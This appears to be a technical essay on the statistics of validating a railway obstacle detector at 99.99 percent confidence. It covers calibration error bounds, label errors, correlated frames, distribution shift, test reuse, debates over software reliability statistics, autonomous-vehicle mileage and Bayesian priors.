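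The main formula comes from a trade-off. Suppose a team divides the whole confidence scale into B groups of equal width. Within a group, the gap varies by at most L/B, so averaging over the group causes an error of at most about that size. Chance adds an error of about √(εB/m). Using more groups lowers the first error and raises the second. They balance when B is about (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and the ECE estimate is then off by about

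(Lε/m)^(1/3).

A team therefore needs about L/ε² labels to estimate the ECE to within ε. For an error rate of 0.0001 and L = 1, that is 100 million labels. Wang also argues that miscalibration becomes detectable at about 1/ε labels, or 10,000 here. Both numbers leave out constant factors.

The formula is a reasonable upper limit on the labels needed, but Wang's proofs that no method can do better have serious gaps. In one appendix, Wang argues that a tester can't reliably tell apart many possible detectors whose gap is +h in some groups and −h in others. But these detectors all have an ECE of exactly h, so estimating the ECE doesn't require telling them apart. Another appendix relies on a 1999 theorem about noisy signals and holds the error rate fixed while the number of labels grows without limit, so it doesn't show how many labels a team needs when the error rate is as small as 0.0001.

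The main proof assumes that many scores lie in a window centred on 1 − ε and treats the window's width as a constant. But a score can't exceed 1, so the window can be at most 2ε wide. If all the scores lie in such a window, the B groups only have to cover a range of 2ε, and the gap varies by at most 2Lε/B within each group. Balancing this variation against chance gives an error of about (2Lε²/m)^(1/3), which falls to ε at m = 2L/ε. For an error rate of 0.0001 and L = 1, this is 20,000 labels instead of 100 million, again ignoring constants. So on the order of 100 million labels are enough under Wang's assumptions, but the paper doesn't show that a detector with such high scores needs that many.

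The detection threshold rests on a simpler argument, which assumes that every output has confidence 1 − ε and that the true error rate is either ε or 2ε. With 1/ε labels, a team expects one error if the rate is ε and two if it is 2ε, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε is 10,000 labels. A test with a 90 percent chance of accepting a detector whose error rate is ε, and a 5 percent chance of accepting one whose rate is 2ε, takes about 127,500, nearly 13 times as many. The argument also doesn't show that 1/ε labels are enough when the miscalibration varies across many confidence levels.

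Wang treats the formula as an exact "noise floor" and uses it to dismiss Guo and colleagues' 0.012, but the formula can't justify that while its constants are unknown. The paper also shows signs of haste, such as a reference list that adds two people who were not authors to Hu and colleagues' paper.

### Testing without labels, or with chosen ones

Wang also claims that a model's outputs provide no information about its calibration without labels. The proof compares a calibrated model with one whose accuracy exceeds its confidence by as much as 1, which is impossible when confidence is already near 1, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Replacing the second model with one that is always wrong fixes the proof. Both models could give the same outputs on the same images, so no calculation on those outputs alone can distinguish them.

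Wang extends the claim to using one language model to judge another, however capable the judge. This goes too far, because a judge whose accuracy has been measured can provide useful labels even if they are imperfect. But to test a 99.99 percent claim, the judge would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly rejected one right answer in 1,000, its mistakes would outnumber a calibrated model's errors by ten to one.

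The paper also proposes letting the auditor choose which confidence levels to test. This is supposed to reduce the error to about √(ε/m) and remove L from the formula, so that estimating the ECE to within ε would take only about 1/ε labels. The proof assumes that the gap between accuracy and confidence can be close to zero only over a narrow range of scores. But L only limits how quickly the gap can change, so the gap can stay near zero over the whole scale, as it does in a well-calibrated model.

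In Wang's experiment, choosing the levels did reduce the error faster for three language models on the MMLU exam. But these models had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.26, so the experiment didn't test the case where the proof fails.

A large ECE can show that a model is badly overconfident, even though a small one can't show that 99.99 percent confidence is deserved. In the same data, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a softmax confidence above 99 percent on 92 percent of the questions, but answered 27 percent of all questions wrong. Even if all its less confident answers were wrong, about 21 percent of the confident ones must have been wrong too. Its ECE of 0.26 makes this overconfidence obvious.

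### Why one group needs fewer labels

The number of labels needed for a detector that reports 99.99 percent confidence depends heavily on what the team wants to know. The last three rows leave out constant factors.

| Question | Conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the top group's error rate at most 0.0001? | Independent draws, 95 percent statistical confidence | 29,956, all right |
| Is the top group's error rate 0.0001 or 0.0002? | Independent draws, risks of 5 and 10 percent | about 127,500 |
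| Is the model calibrated, or at a distance of at least 0.0001? | Hu and colleagues' test, no smoothness needed | 10^8 |
| Is the model calibrated, or is its ECE at least 0.0001? | Hu and colleagues' lower bound for common ECE variants | at least 10^10 |
| What is the ECE, to within 0.0001? | Wang's upper limit, with ε = 0.0001 and L = 1 | 10^8 |

Tests for a whole model have to detect miscalibration at any confidence level, including near 50 percent, where outcomes vary most. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an output that is right half the time and about 0.0001 for one that is wrong once in 10,000. At the same risks as in the second row, telling a model that is right 50 percent of the time from one that is right 49.99 percent of the time takes about 214 million labels. Detecting a gap of the same size in the top group takes about 127,500.

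The single-group test also has only one unknown, the group's error rate, so the team doesn't have to estimate many small gaps and add them up, and it doesn't matter how smoothly accuracy changes from one score to the next. The thin stripes don't matter either if the train treats every output in the group the same way, because its passengers face the group's average error rate. But the stripes matter if another program uses the exact scores in a calculation, and a test of the group's average can't detect them.

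A team that publishes an ECE should also publish how many labelled outputs its top group contained and how many of them were wrong, because nobody can recover those two numbers from the score.

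## When do the counted examples misrepresent real use?

The counts of labelled outputs and errors in the top group bound the error rate only if every label is right, the outputs are independent draws from the distribution found in real use, and the detector in use is the one the team tested. At a limit of 0.0001, a small departure from any of these conditions can matter more than the sampling error the formula allows for.

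### Wrong labels

Suppose the people who label the images wrongly mark an obstacle on one clear track in 1,000. A perfect detector will disagree with about 30 of 30,000 labels and fail the error-free test. To have at least a 50 percent chance of passing, it needs labels with no more than about one such mistake in 43,000.

The labels in published test sets are far less accurate than that. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten such sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program used a trained model to flag implausible labels, and five people then reviewed each flagged example (or a sample of them, in the two largest sets). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. The error rates ran from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 percent for a set of doodles, with an average of at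 least 3.3 percent. Even the MNIST rate would produce about 45 false errors in a test of 29,956 outputs. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

Northcutt and colleagues found that 5.8 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a complete relabelling of the same images and finds that the old errors carry over into other test sets built from them. Using the new labels, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) puts the share of wrong original labels at 11.1 percent. An older relabelling gives 15.7 percent, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of the images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that about 5 percent of the images it relabelled fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. "Obstacle" and "track clear"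 are easier to tell apart than 1,000 classes, but the railway needs a label error rate thousands of times lower than these.

The usual remedy is to recheck the images where the detector and the label disagree. This takes little work because there are few such images, and if the detector is good, most of them turn out to be mislabelled. Guo found wrong labels on 61 percent of the ImageNet images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. The second labeller should not know what the detector reported, because Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) found in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that annotators tend to confirm a class suggested to them, though the effect was weak or absent in one of their street-scene datasets.

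Re-checking disagreements can't find an obstacle that both the labeller and the detector missed, because then the two agree. This kind of label error is more dangerous and seems to be more common. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four well-known sets of images and found that missing objects were the main problem in each. In two sets of street scenes, the original labels missed 41.5 percent of the visible objects (KITTI) and 11.1 percent (Cityscapes), though the KITTI figure includes regions that its makers had chosen to ignore. Many of the missing objects were small, but some were at least 40 pixels tall and recognised by annotators with high agreement. The number of these larger missing objects was equal to 2.4 percent of the number of original labels in KITTI and 3.6 percent in Cityscapes. For the new labels, annotators went over each image three times to add overlooked objects, and expert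 reviewers still found 11.6 percent of the objects missing in KITTI and 3.8 percent in Cityscapes.

If the labeller overlooks a share s of the obstacles that the detector overlooks, the test reveals only 1 − s of the real errors and needs 1/(1 − s) times as many error-free examples. With s at 11.6 percent, a 99.99 percent claim takes about 33,900 examples instead of 29,956. With s at one half, it takes about 59,900. One half may be more realistic, since small, dark or half-hidden objects are hard for both the labeller and the detector to see.

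Training can make this worse. Northcutt and colleagues compared a large network with a much smaller one on ImageNet pictures with wrong labels that people could correct. The large network did better than the small one when scored against the wrong labels and worse when scored against the corrected ones, so it had learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. If the same people label a train detector's training and test examples, the detector can learn their mistakes, and the test will then count those errors as right answers.

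An ordinary audit of the labels is far too imprecise to rule this out. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that it took about 1,400 to 1,540 checked labels to estimate the error rate of some 31,000 ImageNet labels, about 8 percent, to within two percentage points. Two points is 200 times the detector's limit. To show directly that no more than 1 in 10,000 agreed "track clear" outputs hides an obstacle, somebody who doesn't share the first labeller's blind spots would have to label 29,956 of them again and find no obstacles. That is as many labels as the original test needed. On a railway, the team may be able to do less labelling by using later frames to label earlier ones, at least for objects that stay where they are, because an object that covers a few pixels at 500 metres is plain to see at 50.

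### Many frames from one drive

Consecutive frames from a camera on a train show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a fallen branch in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly errors within one drive are correlated. It is 0 if errors are independent across frames, and 1 if the detector is either right on every frame of a drive or wrong on every frame.

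The variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). The number of errors in m frames has m of these variances, plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each, so its total variance is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It is the number of correlated examples that provide as much information as one independent example. With 100 frames per drive and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so a test that would need 30,000 independent examples needs 327,000 frames. The table shows how large an error-free test must be for 99.99 percent, at 95 percent statistical confidence and ρ = 0.1.

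| Frames labelled per drive | Design effect | Labelled frames | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 10 | 1.9 | about 57,000 | about 5,700 |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 327,000 | about 3,270 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | about 3 million | about 3,020 |

One drive never counts for more than 1/ρ independent examples, which is 10 here, however many frames the team labels. Labelling 1,000 frames per drive instead of 100 takes nine times as many labels in total and saves only about 250 drives.

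For rare errors the design effect is only a rough guide, because it describes how widely the error count varies, whereas the error-free test depends on the chance of seeing no errors. Two detectors can have the same error rate of 0.0001 and the same ρ of 0.1 but need very different tests. If the first makes all its errors in one drive out of 1,000, where it gets a tenth of the frames wrong, a test needs about 3,000 drives, or 300,000 frames, to have a 95 percent chance of including an error. This is close to the number the design effect gives. If the second gets every frame wrong in one drive out of 100,000 and otherwise makes isolated errors, about 33,000 frames are enough, because a test of that size is likely to include an isolated error.

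If the team knows ρ, the correlation between errors, the design effect almost never gives too few examples for an error-free test. But the team needs errors to estimate ρ, and a detector that is about to pass makes very few. The team might estimate ρ from the more frequent mistakes the detector makes at lower confidence, but its rare mistakes may not be equally correlated. If the team plans for a ρ of 0.1 and the true value is 0.5, a detector whose error rate is at the limit can have up to a 52 percent chance of passing the test in the third row of the table, instead of 5 percent.

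The safest design is to label one randomly chosen frame from each drive, as in the first row, so that the team doesn't need to know ρ. But taking one frame per drive gives long drives the same weight as short ones, so the team has to choose drives with probability proportional to their length. The drives also have to be independent of each other, which 30,000 drives in one dry summer are not.

### Conditions missing from the test

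Suppose a team collects its images between April and October. In use, one in 1,000 of the detector's "track clear" reports at 99.99 percent or above comes from a snow-covered line, and 10 percent of those are wrong. If w is the share of reports made in snow, the error rate in use is

p_use = (1 − w) × p_test + w × p_snow.

The snow adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 to the error rate, which is the entire limit, so the claim is true only if the detector makes no mistakes in other weather. If the summer test showed an error rate of at most 0.0001, the rate in use could be almost 0.0002.

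A random sample from the whole year would have given some protection, even if nobody on the team had thought of snow. It would have contained about 30 snow reports, about three of them wrong, and the detector would have failed the test with a probability of 95 percent. But no sample can include a line that isn't open yet or a camera that the railway will fit next year. If the team knows nothing about how the detector behaves in such a condition, the cautious assumption is that every report there is wrong. The claim then fails on those reports alone unless they make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all reports.

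When a condition is in the test but too rare there, the test can understate the error rate in use only by a limited factor. If no kind of scene is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most r times the error rate in the test. For r = 2, the team can still support the 0.0001 claim by showing that the error rate in the test is at most 0.00005, which takes 59,914 outputs without an error.

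Safety engineers often state this condition more strictly. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that inputs in future use must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the test, not just a similar one. Their example is a program that stops doing its job when a certain combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. If this combination never came up in the program's recorded history but occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail there despite its clean record. Taken literally, their condition would rule out almost every test, since next year's traffic is never identical to last year's. The mixture formula shows how much difference is tolerable, since a combination that turns up once in a million uses adds one in a million to the failure rate.

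The bigger difficulty is that a team may not know what its system depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors who switched on a GPS jammer next to software whose developer had assured them it didn't use GPS. The software soon stopped working. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, retells the case of a ship's radar that failed in a similar trial because one small component took its timing from GPS satellites, although the manufacturer said the radar didn't use GPS. A train detector could depend, without its team knowing, on how the camera compresses images. A software update to the camera might then change the detector's error rate even if the network stayed the same.

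### New versions and old test images

After a failed test, the developers will usually change the detector. Earlier successes are then weak evidence about the new version, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as a new one and counting only what it has done since the last repair. He cites data on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such a fault barely improves reliability, and the repair may introduce one that shows up every week.

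Restarting the count limits the chance of a false pass in each test, but the chance of at least one false pass still grows with the number of tests. Suppose the developers submit ten versions in turn, each tested on fresh images and each with an error rate at the limit. As with ten groups tested side by side, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. The same correction to δ = 0.005, which requires 52,981 error-free outputs per test, brings it below 5 percent. If the team doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can use a δ of 0.05/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th version, because these values never add up to more than 0.05. The first version then needs about 36,900 error-free outputs and the tenth about 77,000.

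Labelling new images for every version is expensive, so teams are tempted to reuse the old ones. Reusing them can make the test worthless if the developers have seen the errors. A detector with an error rate of 0.0005, five times the limit, makes about 15 errors in 29,956 outputs. If the developers add those 15 images to the training data, the next version may well pass without an error, even though its error rate on the line has hardly changed.

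Reusing the test images is safe if somebody outside the team keeps them and reports only "pass" or "fail". As long as every answer is "fail", the developers learn nothing that would help them fit the next version to these images. The chance of a false pass in ten attempts is then at most ten times the chance in one, so a test of 52,981 outputs at δ = 0.005 keeps the chance over all ten below 5 percent. Reporting the number of errors, or which images they were on, breaks this guarantee.

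Researchers have used ImageNet's validation images for years without any such protection. Guo notes that all models score lower on newer test sets collected by the same procedure. Overuse of the old images would cause such a drop, but so would slightly harder new images.

### The dispute over failure statistics for software

Some engineers think these statistics are unsuitable for most software, however carefully they are used. Daniels and Tudor call the binomial model "fundamentally flawed" for this purpose because it assumes that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. Tudor (2015) had earlier argued to Littlewood, in the mailing-list exchange *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, that a program that fails on some input will always fail on that input, so it either works in its context of use or it doesn't. Littlewood answers that the randomness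 is in which inputs arrive, as it is for the train detector.

The sceptics have support in aviation. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, offers no guidance on statistical reliability models because they did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". It also warns against reading a failure rate into the level to which developers have built their software. Approval rests instead on evidence that they followed prescribed steps in writing and checking it. Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner carrying passengers was lost because software built to the standard's previous edition failed to meet its requirements. (This leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were unsafe, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.)

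Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that this is also a statistical argument, but one that gives no statistics. It would need evidence that most of these systems achieved the required failure rate of one in a billion, and that they did so because they followed the standard. They agree that the safety record is extraordinary, but a good record after decades of flying doesn't show that confidence was justified before the first flight.

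In support of their objection, Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program whose counter overflows on its 65,536th run, after 65,535 correct ones. Ladkin replies that the model was never meant for this case. A tester must first define what counts as one trial, and each trial must start from the same state, for instance after a reset. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing. A network that judges each image separately also stores nothing between images, so the objection barely applies to it. The objection does apply if the detector combines several frames, or if the camera sets its exposure from earlier ones. For such systems, Ladkin and Littlewood propose treating everything between two resets as a single input. For the train, one trial might then be a whole approach to a stretch of track, and the team would need 29,956 approaches instead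 of 29,956 frames.

Another example is a program that can't handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then break down. Littlewood and Strigini call such a test a textbook mistake, because it has to sample all the dates on which the program will run. They are right, but the tester has to know that the date matters. In ordinary software, engineers can try to separate the part that uses the date and analyse it on its own, as Ladkin suggests, but nobody can do this with the part of a neural network that responds to snow. The objection is therefore stronger against a classifier than against the programs that Daniels and Tudor had in mind.

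They also point out that defects cluster, and that about 80 percent of the components in one numerical library had none. Ladkin doesn't see what this has to do with the model, and he is right for independent draws, where only the average error rate matters. But clustering matters after an error. If the detector misses a person at one tunnel mouth, it will probably miss people at others, and the developers should look for those misses before they retrain it.

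Software can also have hidden features, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, which opened after an odd series of keystrokes. Ladkin says that if such triggers occur by chance, the failures they cause are part of the failure rate. He concedes that triggers that don't occur by chance are harder to model. For a classifier, these would include a pattern designed to fool it. An attacker doesn't choose images at random, so no number of ordinary test images can bound the risk.

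Daniels and Tudor argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two equivalent, but he counts separate trials that each start afresh, which assumes that nothing builds up slowly during a long run and changes the results. On a train's camera, for example, dirt could build up on the lens, and a test on freshly cleaned cameras would not show its effect.

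The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Ladkin agrees that nobody can just look up a number in IEC 61508 and apply it to a program. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the binomial model doesn't always fit, and defend it mainly for systems such as reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands and each outcome is plausibly independent of the last. The British reactor Sizewell B shows why sampling matters. According to Littlewood, the tests that informed the original judgement of its protection software were intensive but did not represent real demands, so they could not directly support a failure probability. Experts weighed them with other evidence and settled on 10^-3 instead of the 10^-4 first required. Littlewood and Strigini report that later statistical tests confirmed the 10^-3 figure.

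Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Littlewood objects that a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. An obstacle detector barely has a specification, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a person on the track. Its developers therefore can't rely on proof as much as the makers of aircraft software can, and more of their safety argument has to rest on counted examples.

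## How far can testing and prior evidence support a high-integrity claim?

Safety engineers usually limit dangerous failures per hour of operation, whereas an error rate applies to single outputs. A train detector that judges 10 images a second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, it makes 3.6 errors an hour. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate for their freight train at 10^-7 hazards an hour. If every error were a hazard, the error rate could be no higher than

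10^-7 / 36,000 = 2.8 × 10^-12 per output,

which is 36 million times lower than 0.0001. By the rule of three, it would take about 1.1 trillion error-free outputs to show this. At 10 a second, they would take the same 30 million hours as a failure-free run, so counting frames instead of hours saves no time.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same conversion for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a limit of 10^-9 for the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With 10 inputs a second, the software may fail on no more than 2.8 × 10^-15 of its inputs. A program that just meets this limit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

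These limits are so strict because fleets are large and stay in service for decades. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a critical aircraft system that fails once in 10^9 hours has about a 10 percent chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A hundred trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would accumulate 15 million hours over the same period, so the railway should expect one or two hazards at a rate of 10^-7 an hour.

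### From frames to obstacles

The detector has to find an obstacle while the train can still stop, so missing it at 500 metres does no harm if the detector reports it at 450. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and let q be the share of obstacles that the detector misses for the whole approach. The hazard rate is then 0.001 × q per hour, so q can be at most 0.0001 if the limit is 10^-7 per hour. An error-free test of that claim takes 29,956 approaches to an obstacle instead of a trillion frames. The error rate among "track clear" reports can't replace this test, because a detector that misses every obstacle can still deserve 99.99 percent confidence when obstacles are rare.

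Waiting for 29,956 real obstacles would again take 30 million hours. The team saves time only if it can stage obstacles or find recordings of them. At ten minutes per staged approach, the test would take about 5,000 hours, but the team would have to show that the staged obstacles are representative of real ones.

Butler and Finelli make a similar point about systems that rarely receive an input. If a system just meets a failure probability limit of 10^-9 over ten hours, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure is 1.1 million years at 10 inputs a second, but only 1.3 years at one input a day. They add that testers can't choose how often a system receives inputs, and that checking an answer, which for a detector means labelling the input, often takes longer than producing the answer.

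The system can also combine several frames before it decides. Suppose the train brakes if the detector reports an obstacle in any of five frames, and the detector misses the obstacle in 10 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, it misses all five with a probability of 0.1^5, or 0.00001. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises, the probability is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 = 0.00101,

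and adding more frames hardly reduces it.

Filters that suppress false alarms make misses more likely. If misses are independent and the train brakes only when at least three of the five frames show an obstacle, it fails to brake 0.86 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent when one frame is enough. A filter's effect also depends on how errors cluster. An average of 3.6 wrong frames an hour could come from isolated errors, which a filter can remove, or from one run of 36 wrong frames every ten hours, which lasts 3.6 seconds and gets through most filters.

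### An even chance of another 50 minutes

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how long a system is likely to keep running after a test without failures. They assume a constant failure rate λ and start from a form of ignorance in which every value of λ is equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) under that density:

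∫ t₀ × e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance of survival is one half. An observer who starts from this kind of ignorance therefore has to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of another billion. For a 90 percent chance of survival, the period ahead can be only one-ninth as long as the test.

The same result holds almost exactly for single outputs. After 29,956 error-free outputs, a detector has an even chance of getting all of the next 29,956 right. At 10 outputs a second, producing that many takes about 50 minutes.

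Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting point is unrealistic. They therefore calculate how strong an earlier belief would have to be. In their example, the belief must be strong enough that a 1,000-hour test without a failure leaves the system with an even chance of surviving a million hours. Two beliefs that meet this requirement supply nearly all the final confidence before the test. One is just strong enough and gives the system a 46 percent chance of surviving that long, which the test raises to 50 percent. The other starts at 49.9 percent.

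So strong a belief is hard to justify. One possible justification is the development method's track record. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and we started out knowing nothing about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. There is no obvious way to measure it for a retrained network either.

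The trend in failures during debugging does little to support a high-integrity claim, because later repairs tend to remove rarer faults. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated a trend of this kind. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft limit, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years on average.

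Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their argument still valid about 20 years after writing it. Computers had become fast and cheap enough for engineers to run very long tests on simulated equipment. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the testers can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, which for a detector depends on the labels.

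They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. They think the limit depends on the system, on what is known about similar systems, and on how much testing someone can pay for.

### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

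Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has nearly covered the first distance, 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the cars drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

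But there has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. The national death rate includes such crashes, whoever is at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to 4.744 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8, or about 435 million miles. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

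Clubic also reports that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show fatal crashes separately. The comparison with human drivers covers only city streets, so even a longer record there would not be directly comparable with a death rate for all American roads.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does no worse. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The study had to estimate which of Waymo's minor crashes a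 human driver would have reported to the police, but the 81 percent gap is large enough to allow for some error in that estimate.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software engineer Derek Jones (2025) objects to the 400-year estimate. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that the number of years depends on an arbitrary fleet size, but the number of miles doesn't. Running 100,000 cars is also hardly a test before release, because the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

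Jones was replying to Strigini, who had defended the calculation on the same mailing list. Strigini accepts that it assumes neither the car nor its use changes, and that this is normally wrong, but he still finds it useful as a check. If a claim lacks support even when every mile counts as relevant evidence, it has less support when some of the miles come from older software or easier roads.

### What a prior can save

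A Bayesian calculation, like the one that Littlewood and Wright used after a failed test, can combine test results with other evidence. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that somebody gives to the possible error rates before the test. If the team treats all error rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that the error rate exceeds a limit L after n error-free outputs is

(1 − L)^(n + 1).

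As in the reactor test, this prior saves exactly one example, so the team needs 29,955 error-free outputs instead of 29,956.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard prior for a state of ignorance, gives more weight to error rates near 0 and near 1. With this prior, about 19,200 error-free outputs are enough, even though the team has no new evidence about its detector. A detector exactly at the limit would pass this shorter test 15 percent of the time instead of 5, so the team needs fewer labels but runs a greater risk of accepting a bad detector.

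The team could save more labels with a prior that reflects real knowledge. Suppose it starts with all error rates equally likely, then adds credit for 20,000 error-free outputs that it has not labelled. It then needs only 9,955 labelled outputs, all error-free. But that credit makes the team 86 percent sure that the detector meets the limit before it labels any images.

Results from an earlier version of the detector could justify the credit only if retraining had not increased the error rate, and the team would need labels to check that. Good results on public image collections are weak evidence of an error rate of 0.0001 on a particular line. A prior can therefore help only if the team already has strong evidence to base it on.

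### From a single stated belief

Few experts can give a probability for every possible error rate. They may only be able to say, for instance, that they are 95 percent sure the rate is at most 0.0001. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows what follows from one such statement.

Let y be the limit and x the expert's doubt about it, here 0.0001 and 0.05. The worst case that fits the statement puts all the remaining belief on the highest rates allowed. With probability 1 − x, the error rate is exactly y, and with probability x, every output is wrong. The chance that the next output is wrong is then

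(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For the train detector, this comes to 0.0501. An expert who is 95 percent sure that the detector errs at most once in 10,000 outputs must allow for a chance of about 1 in 20 that the next output is wrong. The remaining 5 percent doubt accounts for nearly all of that figure, so lowering y from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would hardly change it.

Doubt here means the expert's own probability that the claim is false, so a team can't use the 5 percent from a statistical test for it.

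Bishop and colleagues wanted to examine an argument they had met in the assessment of Sizewell B's protection software. The argument was roughly that assessors who are reasonably confident of a failure probability below 10^-4 can claim 10^-3 and treat it as certain, because it is ten times more cautious. By the formula, this works only if the assessors are at least 99.91 percent sure of the 10^-4, which is much stronger than reasonable confidence.

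### Adding a short test to the belief

A detector that was wrong every time would fail on the first labelled output, so even a short test rules out the worst case above. *Conservative Bayesian inference* finds the prior that fits the expert's statement and leaves the highest chance of an error on the next output, given the test result. Bishop and colleagues prove that this worst prior has only two possible error rates, y with weight 1 − x and a higher rate z with weight x. An error-free test almost rules out a very high z, and a low z adds little to the chance of an error, so the worst z lies in between. It falls as the test gets longer.

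In one of their examples, an expert is 99 percent confident that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than 0.0005. Before any testing, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.0105. After only 50 demands without a failure, it is at most 0.00057.

The same calculation for the train detector, with a limit of 0.0001, gives these upper bounds on the chance that the next output is wrong:

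| Belief in the limit before the test | No outputs tested | 1,000 error-free | 10,000 error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.0501 | 0.00012 | 0.000102 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.00038 | 0.000128 |

Most of the low estimate in the first row comes from the prior belief rather than the 1,000 labels. Someone who started by treating all error rates as equally likely would put the chance of an error at about 0.001 after the same 1,000 outputs, eight times the first row's figure.

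The table also doesn't show that the error rate is within the limit. The expert's doubt could all be about rates just above 0.0001, and a run of error-free outputs is almost as likely at a rate of 0.000101 as at 0.0001. An expert who was 95 percent sure of the limit before the test might be no surer after 10,000 error-free outputs. The bound on the chance of an error in the next output can't fall below 0.0001 either, because the expert hasn't said how likely lower rates are.

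### The probability of perfection

Bishop and colleagues offer a way past that floor. The expert can also give a probability that the system has no faults at all. For a small program that decides when a door may open, an expert might put this at 10 percent, and otherwise expect a failure rate of exactly 0.0001. After 29,956 demands without a failure, the chance that the program is faultless has risen to

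0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69 percent.

After 100,000 demands it is above 99.9 percent. A faultless program passes any test, so each success slightly favours that explanation.

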